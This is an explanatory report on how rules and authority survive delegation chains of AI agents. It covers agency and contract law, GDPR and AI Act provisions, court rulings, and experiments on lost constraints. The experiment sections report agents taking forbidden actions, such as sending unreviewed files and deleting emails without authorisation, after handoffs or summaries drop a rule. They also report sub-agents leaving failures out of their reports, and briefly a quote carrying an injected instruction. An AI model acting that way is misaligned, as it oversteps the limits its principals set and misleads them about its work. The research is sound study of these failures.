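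In much of the United States, the firm could pursue C's company directly for disloyalty or for disobeying an instruction, if C's company is legally a subagent. In Ireland, the firm would normally have to go through B's company.

If B's company had no authority to delegate the work, section 2350 of the California Civil Code makes B's company the principal of C's company and leaves the firm with "no connection" to C's company. That protects the firm from C's actions, but the firm then can't rely on agency law to make C's company hand over records or delete the addresses.

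Under section 2351, an agent who lawfully appoints a subagent isn't responsible to outsiders for what the subagent does. If C's conduct harms a vendor, the vendor can't hold B's company liable merely for appointing C's company. In Norman and Reed's logic, responsibility passes back up the chain at every hop, with no such exception.

### Limits that the vendor can't see

The firm may have to pay more than the €60,000 that B's company is authorised to spend. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for it. DeMott notes that the principal's private restrictions have no effect against such an outsider.

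Suppose the firm has told a vendor that B's company buys for it, and the vendor has already filled several larger orders that B's company placed for the firm. B then orders laptops for €63,000. The vendor has no reason to suspect a cap, so the firm probably owes the full price. The firm can try to recover the extra €3,000 from B's company, which broke the firm's instructions. If A had placed the order, there would be no other company to recover the money from.

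Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, cancelling an agent's actual authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission to act. A vendor that checks a list of revoked credentials every hour might therefore be entitled to payment for an order placed 20 minutes after the firm cancelled the job, particularly if the firm agreed to hourly checks.

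If a credential states the cap, the vendor's system can refuse the €63,000 order, and a vendor that accepts it anyway can hardly claim that it reasonably believed B had authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outsiders verify each delegation through such credentials instead of relying on appearances. It also cautions that courts have yet to work out how agency doctrines apply to AI agents. Agency doctrine may matter less when the firm's own software places the order, because a court could treat the order as the firm's act.

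B could also order the laptops without mentioning the firm. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that an agent who conceals the principal, or reveals only that one exists, becomes a party to the contract. The vendor can then demand payment from B's company, which gives the company a reason to say whom it's buying for. That liability doesn't influence B, which is a program, unless its operator builds the disclosure in.

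### Delegating a contractual duty

Agency law may not apply if B's company is an ordinary supplier, and the firm then depends on its contract with that company. Suppose B's company has promised the firm to report delays within a day and pays C's company to do the reporting. If C then fails to report a delay, B's company is still liable to the firm, because delegating a contractual duty doesn't by itself release the party who delegated it. In the United States, this rule appears in section 318 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* and, for sales of goods, in section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code.

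B's company is released from its duty only if the firm agrees. The usual method is a novation, in which all three companies agree that C's company will replace B's company. Singh's 1999 definition of delegation works like a novation that doesn't need the creditor's consent. The later version, which keeps the first debtor responsible, is closer to ordinary contract law.

The firm may prefer to keep B's company liable, but the claim is worth no more than B's company can pay. Contracts for online services also often limit damages, for instance to the fees paid over the previous year. If the price search cost €200, a claim for a leaked staff directory may not cover a lawyer's fees.

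Suing C's company is harder because, as a general rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The firm has a contract with B's company, which has a separate contract with C's company. When C leaks the addresses, the firm suffers the loss but has no contract with C's company, while B's company has that contract but may have lost nothing itself. The firm might still have a claim in another area of law, such as negligence or confidentiality, but it would have to prove more than that C's company broke its contract.

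One solution is to give the firm rights under the contract between B's company and C's company. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and the contract doesn't indicate otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, so "any client whose data the supplier receives" could be enough. American courts similarly let intended beneficiaries sue, but not people who merely happen to benefit. Commercial contracts often exclude such rights, so the firm has to ask for them in its own contract with B's company. Alternatively, C's company can sign a short agreement with the firm.

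A right to sue is of little use if the firm never learns of the breach. An audit clause in its contract with B's company lets the firm inspect that company's records, but not those of C's company. B's company has to obtain the same right against C's company on the firm's behalf, and C's company may object to an outside firm reading its logs. The companies could appoint an independent auditor who reports only whether C received the addresses and where they went.

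Flow-down clauses extend all of these terms along the whole chain only if they require each subcontractor to impose the full set, including the flow-down clause itself, on its own subcontractors. If B's company only has to impose the privacy and audit terms on its subcontractors, C's company is bound by those terms but doesn't have to pass them on to a fourth company it hires.

Lawyers usually negotiate flow-down terms over days or weeks, but B might choose C in under a second. To handle this, B's company could limit B to subcontractors that have already signed, or use a marketplace whose members all accept the same terms. Otherwise B may automatically accept C's standard terms, which are unlikely to let the firm conduct an audit.

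### Personal data: the most developed flow-down rule

European Union law makes flow-down mandatory for personal data. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, gives the data to a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. In the laptop order, the firm is the controller of its staff directory. If A sends the addresses to B and B forwards them to C for quotes, B's company is normally a processor and C's company a sub-processor.

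| Rule in Article 28 | Application to the staff addresses |
| --- | --- |
| The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees | The firm must assess B's company before A sends anything |
| A contract must bind the processor to documented instructions | B's company may use the addresses only as the firm has instructed |
| The processor needs the controller's prior written authorisation to engage another processor | B's company can't bring in C's company on its own initiative |
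| The same data protection obligations must bind the next processor by contract | C's company must accept the terms that B's company accepted |
| The first processor remains fully liable to the controller if the next one fails | The firm can claim from B's company for a leak at C's company |

Authorisation can be specific, naming C's company, or general. Under a general authorisation, B's company must tell the firm before it adds or replaces a sub-processor, so that the firm can object. An agent that chooses a different shipping service for each order would have trouble giving useful notice. B's company could instead notify the firm of a fixed list of services and restrict B to that list.

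Some duties in the contract are obligations that no enforcement point could impose by blocking an action. B's company must delete or return the data when the service ends, supply the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits. It must also tell the firm immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. This last duty resembles the "friction" that Tomašev and colleagues want from AI agents, but the law places it on the company.

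Article 28 permits the transfer of staff data under conditions, so it doesn't enforce the firm's own rule that no staff data may leave. If A sent the addresses to B despite the rule, the firm made the first mistake, because A is the firm's software. Without a suitable contract with B's company, the firm would have breached Article 28 before C received anything.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 22/2024 that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain and however low the risk. B's company therefore can't treat the identity of C's company as a trade secret once personal data is involved. If a credential format hides part of the chain, as some of those proposed by Prasad and colleagues do, the controller would need to get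 this information another way.

The Board was less demanding about paperwork. A controller must be able to show that its sub-processors offer sufficient guarantees, but it doesn't have to routinely request every sub-processing contract. How far it checks depends on the risk. The firm can start from the information B's company provides and should investigate further if that information looks incomplete or wrong. The firm still makes the final decision on whether to use C's company and is responsible for that decision.

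A breach report relayed through B's company can also reach the firm late. Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach "without undue delay", and gives the controller up to 72 hours to notify the regulator where notification is required. A contract can require C's company to alert the firm and B's company at the same time.

The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for Article 28 contracts require the processor to give the controller third-party rights in its contract with the sub-processor, in case the processor disappears. If B's company becomes insolvent, a claim against it may be worth little, but the firm can end the contract with C's company and tell it to erase or return the addresses.

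Staff whose addresses leak may be in a better position than their employer, because Article 82 lets them claim compensation from a processor that broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. They don't need a contract with the processor to do this. A company responsible for the damage can be liable for all of it, and can then recover the other responsible companies' shares from them. No comparable EU-wide law protects the firm's budget or its list of approved vendors, so those terms bind C's company only if someone writes them into a contract.

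### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act concerns responsibility along the supply chain for AI systems. It matters when an agent's task is "high-risk", a category that includes screening job applicants but not buying laptops. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves, in three situations:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
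- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the firm used a general office agent to rank job applicants, the firm could become the provider under the third rule. The original provider would then have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

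A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If a recruitment system relied on B's company to check references, this rule could require B's company to explain how B works.

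The rule is a limited form of flow-down. It moves information up to the provider, whereas Article 28 of the GDPR passes obligations down to each new processor. The rule doesn't expressly require the supplier to impose the same terms on its own suppliers, so B's company might promise information that only C's company has.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 25 was to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. A company planning around Article 25 should check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to its system.

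### Court rulings on AI agents

The most prominent ruling on AI agents so far came from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits hacking, and a similar California statute.

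In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's systems. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed them without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The court relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a website could bar a company even though users had willingly given the company their passwords. On this view, a user can't pass on permission that the website has withdrawn.

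The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Its central finding, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

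The decision is narrow. The court expressly did not create a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, because it had already resolved the appeal on the question of access. The appeal concerned a preliminary order, so there has been no trial.

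The ruling is hard to apply to a longer chain. Perplexity's users gave instructions directly and reached Amazon through their own computers. If C runs on its operator's servers and searches a vendor's website because B asked it to, the party that "accessed" the website could be the firm, B's company or C's company. Eric Goldman, who commented on McCarthy's analysis, thinks a software provider that does enough to facilitate its users' activities may itself become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much is enough. C's company chooses how C searches and which sites it visits, so it would have more difficulty than Perplexity did in arguing that someone else was using a tool.

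The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that in September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

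A firm with a delegation chain must pass on such conditions along with its other constraints. The firm may have accepted a vendor's ban on AI agents when it opened its account, years before it used any. Unless someone tells A about the ban, and A tells B, an agent could put the firm in breach of a contract that none of the agents has seen.

Courts have also considered whether the company that receives a delegated task can be directly liable to outsiders. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that they could proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using the software, because those employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court allowed older applicants to pursue their age discrimination claims collectively. These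 early rulings under anti-discrimination statutes don't establish that Workday discriminated, but they suggest that a company like B's can't always avoid responsibility by saying it was only working for a client.

### What developers tell their models

Unlike contracts and statutes, developers' rules apply directly to the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, Claude should treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that someone approved the action, rather than as the approval itself. Authority to approve can't expand as it passes down a chain of agents. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, especially if an action is harmful or irreversible, and should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

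Suppose B tells C that the firm's security team has approved a file for release. If C runs on Claude, the rule requires it to treat this as B's report that the team approved the file. C should look for confirmation, such as an entry in the firm's review system or a signed discharge like those used with macaroons. If C can't access either, it may have to hold the file and ask.

The constitution also covers the sending side. Anthropic wants Claude to brief other agents properly, write clear instructions, and make the relevant approvals easy to verify. One test is whether the human principals would approve of a message between agents if they fully understood it. A handoff that called a missing security approval a formality would fail this test. When Claude directs other agents, it relates to them as an operator or user relates to Claude, so a sub-agent should generally follow the orchestrator's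 reasonable instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, ranks instructions by source. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text, files and tool output have no authority by default, although a developer or user can grant them some. The Model Spec also calls for an agreed scope before an agent works independently, including acceptable costs, data sharing and when to pause for approval. The scope must specify whether the agent may use sub-agents. An orchestrator acts as its sub-agents' user and treats what they send back as tool output.

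This protects the orchestrator better than the sub-agent. If C's quote contains an instruction to order the premium package, B should treat the instruction as information, which is the right response to the confused-deputy attack. But if B wrongly tells a sub-agent that the firm has approved an order, the message carries a user's authority. Anthropic's distinction between an approval and a report of one addresses this case more directly.

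Neither document is a contract with the firm, so if C ignores Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals, the rule alone gives the firm no claim against Anthropic or C's company. B and C may also run on models from different developers, so B can't assume that C follows the same rules. Experiments are needed to show whether models obey such rules.

### Official guidance

Governments have mostly published voluntary guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, give agents identities that make their actions traceable, and divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved. Under the framework, people remain accountable even when agents act independently. The advice is sensible for the firm and B's company, but a framework that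 an organisation adopts for itself gives the firm no rights against C's company.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still seeking views in February 2026, when its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked how to handle an agent that acts on someone else's behalf and how to tie its actions to a human's authority. The Internet-Drafts on credentials propose answers to these questions, but NIST had not yet chosen among them.

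*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, deals most directly with chains that cross company boundaries. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, but none can control the whole system. Open environments have no central authority.

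A firm has fewer controls at each successive tier. If it runs every agent, it can change their instructions and inspect their logs. In a federated marketplace, its access to other companies' logs depends on the agreed rules. On the open internet, it may have only its own agent's settings and whatever contract it can get. The Gradient Institute warns that companies can misjudge their tier, because a system designed for human suppliers becomes a multi-company system as soon as a supplier uses an agent. The firm might think it is emailing a salesperson when C is writing the replies.

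According to the framework, agents' tendency to trust upstream requests becomes a risk wherever they can delegate work and nobody rechecks the authority against the principal at each step. Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals would counter this tendency if models followed it.

One control the Gradient Institute recommends is a structured handoff, which replaces free text with a form that has fixed fields. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot to arrange a conference trip, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. With free text, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With the form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the agent stops and asks. The method depends on the form having the right fields. A purchasing form with no field for data restrictions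 would look complete even if the firm's privacy rule were missing.

Bucci and Lu would place a stronger duty on the receiving system. They argue that the terms of a delegation should be passed along with it, and that the receiving system should check whether the scope and conditions still fit the requested action. If it can't verify that an action is authorised, it should decline, even during a network failure. They also want organisations to define in advance when a delegate may refuse, because refusing also has consequences. If C declined a quote request because the firm's server was briefly offline, the laptops might arrive late.

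None of this guidance settles what happens when a company accepts a rule and then breaks it, so those cases are left to contract law and the courts. The Gradient Institute explicitly excludes failures in which a human principal doesn't follow the agreed governance, and it makes no policy recommendations.

### Terms that never arrived

The receiving party's duties are least clear when a term was dropped along the way. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must comply with lawful instructions "received from the principal" or from people the principal designates. If B left the approved-vendor rule out of its brief, C's company never received it and probably didn't disobey any instruction by ordering from an unapproved vendor. B's company may be liable to the firm, but the order has still gone to the wrong vendor.

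C's company might have had a duty to ask. Kolt notes that an agent must interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and in some circumstances must seek clarification. A list of 20 home addresses with no privacy terms might prompt a careful human subcontractor to call the client. There is no settled standard for an AI agent in the same position. Judging C by what a reasonable person would have noticed would push its company to design it to ask more questions. If the standard were what similar software normally does, the company would be excused if most shipping agents never ask.

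It is also unclear whom C should tell. Kolt asks whether a subagent owes its duty to disclose only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. The Restatement makes a legal subagent the principal's agent too, which supports telling the firm directly. But C may not know who the firm is, and its contract with B's company may forbid contact with B's clients.

Many reporting duties depend on what someone knew, and Kolt notes that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to establish what an AI system "knows". Suppose the courier's notice of a four-day delay reaches C at 9:00 on Monday, C files it without comment, and an employee of C's company first reads it on Thursday. A human agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's when it is material to the agent's duties, so if C were an employee, its company would be treated as having known on Monday. Because C is software,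 the company could argue that nobody knew until Thursday. The contract can prevent this argument by starting the one-day limit when C's system logs the notice, whether or not anyone has read it.

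## Experiments on whether constraints survive a handoff

If C never received the approved-vendor rule, C's company may have a defence, but the firm still has an order from the wrong vendor. Experiments can measure how easily a rule gets lost, because the researchers know what they told the first agent and can read every later message. They can also correct a message and see whether the next agent behaves differently. The experiments can't show how often agents in real companies lose rules, because the researchers choose the tasks, the models and the pressure on the agents.

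### A missing approval, handed over in different ways

Sun and colleagues ran the test closest to the firm's security review, with 1,296 episodes and six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified a condition that had to block some action, such as a missing approval for sharing a document. The model then wrote a handoff. An executor that saw the goal and the handoff, but not the policy, picked an action from a fixed list. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every episode and the permissions never changed, so only the handoff varied.

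Suppose a sub-agent of A finds that nobody has reviewed the configuration file that vendors need for an exact quote. The table shows the four parts of this blocking condition in an invented handoff to B, before and after a careless rewrite.

| Part | Handoff before | Handoff after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop status | Do not send the configuration file to any vendor | Vendors need the configuration file today |
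| Prerequisite | A security review, which has not taken place | The security review is under way and can finish later |
| Responsible authority | The firm's security team | Whoever sends the file can check if unsure |
| Fallback | Request the review, and meanwhile get prices for the standard model | None |

Both versions mention the review, so searching for the word "review" would not reveal a problem. But B would hold the file after reading the left-hand version and would probably send it after reading the right-hand one.

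Sun and colleagues compared several ways of writing the handoff. They counted a condition as disabled if the handoff no longer made the action depend on it.

| How the handoff treated the condition | Conditions disabled | Runs with a forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
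| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Multi-hop compression disabled the most conditions but led to only about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. The two measures can differ because a handoff that lacks any of several elements counts as disabled, even though it may still give the executor one clear reason to stop, which may be enough. In a related test, Sun and colleagues added only the stop status to handoffs of a kind that usually failed. They still scored 73.4% of those handoffs as disabled, but forbidden actions fell from 81.2% to zero.

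The kind of damage probably matters too. Compression mostly removes information, and nearly half of the multi-hop handoffs still named the fallback, which an executor can follow without knowing the reason for it. When a handoff leaves the approval to the next agent, the note can look like permission, which is worse than an incomplete note because it gives the executor a reason to go ahead.

### Repairing the handoff or warning the recipient

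Sun and colleagues also took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. With no repair, the executors recognised the blocking condition in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised the condition in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback. This new recommendation can't fully explain the executors' behavior, because forbidden actions stayed at zero when the researchers restored everything except the fallback. When they left out the stop status instead, recognition was only 40.6% and forbidden actions rose to 7.0%.

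A prompt telling the executor to check for visible authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. But it left the handoff unchanged, so 95.3% of the conditions were still disabled in the text. If B has such a prompt, it will hold back the configuration file. If B then forwards the same note to C, whose operator doesn't use one, C may send the file. The firm can ask its own agents to check, but it can't count on every company further down the chain to do the same, whereas a repaired note helps whoever reads it next.

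The size of these effects depends heavily on the set-up. The executors' baseline instructions told them to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which makes a weakened condition more dangerous than it would be without that instruction. Results also varied by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini disabled 22.7% of the blocking conditions and never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro with reasoning on disabled 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs.

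All the tasks were synthetic. In the multi-hop tests, the model wrote every stage and the final handoff in one response, so no message passed between separate agents. But Sun and colleagues repeated some of the tests in two real agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, and multi-hop compression disabled the condition in all eight episodes in each framework.

The scoring combined the handoff-writing model's own labels with text matching. Judgments from a blind panel of five other models matched the scoring in 93% of cases on whether a condition still blocked action, but in only 65% on whether the handoff still named the responsible authority. The evidence that handoffs weaken conditions is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how often they drop the responsible authority.

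### Rules that disappear from an agent's own summary

An agent can lose a rule even without delegating to another agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents periodically replace their older history with a summary. This step, called compaction, is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, when it received a scripted user message such as "continue", it deleted emails without authorisation in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule to the agent reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

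In their larger test, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, though GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. When Wang and colleagues used instructions that already appeared in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%. Rules about how to reach an answer or action were lost most often, which loosely matches Ouchi's finding that behaviour control passes down a human hierarchy less well than output control.

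In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules such as a $100 spending limit and a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was visible. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. Three model judges assessed 81 of the runs after compaction by majority vote. By their assessment, agents broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had lost it and in none where it had survived.

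Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The firm's €60,000 cap and its vendor list are company-specific, so a model's general training won't make up for their loss.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, which is close to a handoff between two agents. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but overall, violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which one acted. A firm that insists on a reliable model for C may therefore gain little if B uses an unreliable one to write the brief. Violations also increased with repeated compaction, rising from zero to 78% over four successive rounds.

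Both studies found that it helps to store the rules separately from the summary. Chen put the exact rule back after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations in the main test returned to zero. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect the user's rules in a separate list, which retained over 90% of them. In their multiple-choice test of behaviour, agents with only the summary chose the compliant option about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two options. With the list attached, they chose it 93% to 96% of the time.

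### A relay that lost almost nothing

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes tests in which models repeatedly translated documents out of English and back. Distortion built up along the chain, which gave the impression that information always decays as it passes between language models. Zeng (2026) got a very different result in *Faithful, Not Corrective*.

Zeng wrote briefs of twelve facts each, including deadlines, quantities and prohibitions, and passed them through six hops. Each model saw only the previous message and had to pass on the complete brief. A strong model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. It kept all of them when Zeng allowed ordinary prose but told it to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. Giving the model some analysis to do at each hop made the messages longer but hardly affected accuracy.

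The same DeepSeek model did badly in two other sets of tests. In Chen's, it broke the rules in 59% of runs after compaction, and in a smaller panel by Sun and colleagues, it disabled more than half of the blocking conditions. The settings weren't identical, but the most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Zeng told the model to copy everything, whereas Chen asked for a short summary, and many of the handoffs in Sun and colleagues' tests pressured the model to treat the condition as minor. Constraints can survive being passed from one model to another, at least when the model is capable and has clear instructions.

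Zeng's result has two limits. It varies by model, and one with only 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82% of the facts after six hops, depending on the format. It also measures only whether a fact is still in the message, not whether the next agent will let it block an action. The careless rewrite of B's handoff, for example, would pass a test that checked only whether the text mentioned a security review.

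Copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model, the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Similarly, if A mistakenly tells B that the cap is €66,000, an accurate relay will pass the wrong figure on to C.

### Notes written from notes

An agent can copy the firm's conditions because their wording is known, but what it discovers as it works is harder to pass on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the agent had to work out. In one, the agent could operate two dials and two buttons, and two of the four lamps on the screen showed in code how to set the dials. Nothing on the screen explained this.

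An agent played each world for up to eight "lives", with a different starting position each time, and scored from 0 to 5. Liu compared one agent that remembered all eight lives with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before. That was enough space in principle. For every world, Liu had a note within that limit that stated all the rules, and models given that note nearly always succeeded.

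All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. A chain of eight agents typically reached the level that a single agent did in about four lives. The models included GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not limited to old or small models. Stronger models lost little in worlds they could work out quickly but a good deal in harder ones that took several lives to understand.

To find the cause, Liu changed what the writer of each note could see and what the next agent received. These are the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

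| What the agent had from earlier lives | Mean score out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

The chain lost 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points in total. Writing each note from the full record recovered 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82 of these, or 70%. The figure was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These percentages come from worlds that Liu picked because the loss was large. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 points, or 61%. Replacing one agent with another caused no measurable loss when the new agent received the full record.

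Most of the rules missing from the notes were ones that nobody had yet worked out. On the ten worst worlds, 65% of the text in GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes described events in a single game, and only 16% stated rules that held in every game. A rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next 89% of the time, close to the 90% in Williamson's example, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Asking the writers to revise the old note or to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points made little difference, because they could no longer see the evidence they needed.

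Suppose four agents in turn each handle one delivery from the same courier, and each delivery arrives a day late even though the courier marked it "on schedule". Each agent sees only one short delay and leaves it out of its note. The fifth agent then trusts the courier's status and reports no delay to the firm. An agent with all four records could have noticed the pattern.

Liu's study doesn't measure how often agents lose a constraint that someone has stated to them. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with mathematical problems, where the first call to the model has all the information it needs. The study splits each problem across several calls, and each later call sees only the previous message. In the worst case, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 15.0% of the problems this way, compared with 55.5% when every call could also see the original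 problem.

In a pipeline where the second message lost information, showing the original problem again to only the stage after that message helped far more than showing it to only the stage before. The wording of the request also mattered. When a stage had to list the quantities in a problem, Bu and colleagues told it to keep "every relationship stated between them", which reduced the loss on one benchmark for all nine models tested.

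A constraint is often a relationship of this kind. A list can keep both "configuration file" and "security review" but lose the fact that one must wait for the other. An agent that has just read the constraint can include this link if asked, unlike Liu's writers, who hadn't yet worked out the rules. Bu and colleagues tested models of up to 24 billion parameters on mathematics, so the size of the benefit for business rules is unknown.

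### Why completion rates understate the loss

Judging handoffs by whether the work gets done, as a company might, would have hidden much of the loss for the four weaker models in Liu's worlds, because they rarely reached the final goal even with full memory. GPT-6 Luna, for example, reached it in 10% of later lives when it kept its memory and 4% in the chain. On the five-point scale, which also counts partial progress, the chain lost 30% of what the model had learned from experience.

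A capable successor can also make up for a bad handoff by doing more work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through their tasks and had others take over. As the successor, the model Qwen solved 46.4% of tasks with only the files and 51.4% with summary notes as well, a difference that could be due to chance. But the notes cut the median number of steps from 99 to 53. Agents without notes spent much of their effort rediscovering what their predecessors had already found.

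A finished task can mislead the firm about whether its constraints survived the handoff. A coding agent can often work out the purpose of an edit from the files, but C can't work out the firm's vendor list from laptop prices. Ignoring a constraint may also make the task easier to finish. B will get its quotes sooner if it sends the configuration file without waiting for the review. The firm therefore has to inspect the handoffs, or at least test for forbidden actions separately from whether the task was finished.

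### Losses on the way back up

Most of these experiments track how instructions pass down a chain of agents. There is less evidence about information coming back up, which the firm's reporting rule depends on. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web with an orchestrator that gave the searches to sub-agents. On facts too recent for the models to know, the single agent was right 75% of the time, and the delegated versions were right 64% to 66% of the time.

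Sometimes the orchestrator added false details to the brief. When asked for the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, one orchestrator told its sub-agent to look for a film. In other cases, a sub-agent didn't mention that a website had refused its request, and the orchestrator sent the sub-agent back to the same site. Telling sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains in accuracy.

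This failure is similar to C's silence about a delay, although a blocked website is less serious than a late delivery and no agent in this study had promised to report anything. It suggests that adding "report any problems" to a brief won't be enough. An orchestrator can also reject a correct report, as one did when a sub-agent's date for a book differed from the one it recalled.

### What to put in a handoff

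The experiments support several practical measures, though not equally well.

| What to provide | In the laptop order | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conditions in their original words, separate from any summary | "At most €60,000, including delivery" | Chen and Wang and colleagues, both testing agents' summaries of their own history |
| All four parts of a blocking condition | "Don't send the file. It needs a review by the security team. Request one, and price the standard model meanwhile." | Sun and colleagues only |
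| An instruction to copy the whole brief onwards | "Include every condition, with names and numbers unchanged" | Zeng only |
| The original material, for whoever writes the next summary | The couriers' own messages, not just B's notes on them | Liu on hidden rules, with related results from Bu and colleagues |
| What the last agent tried and what happened | "Vendor 2's site refuses automated requests" | KC and Budathoki, on coding tasks |

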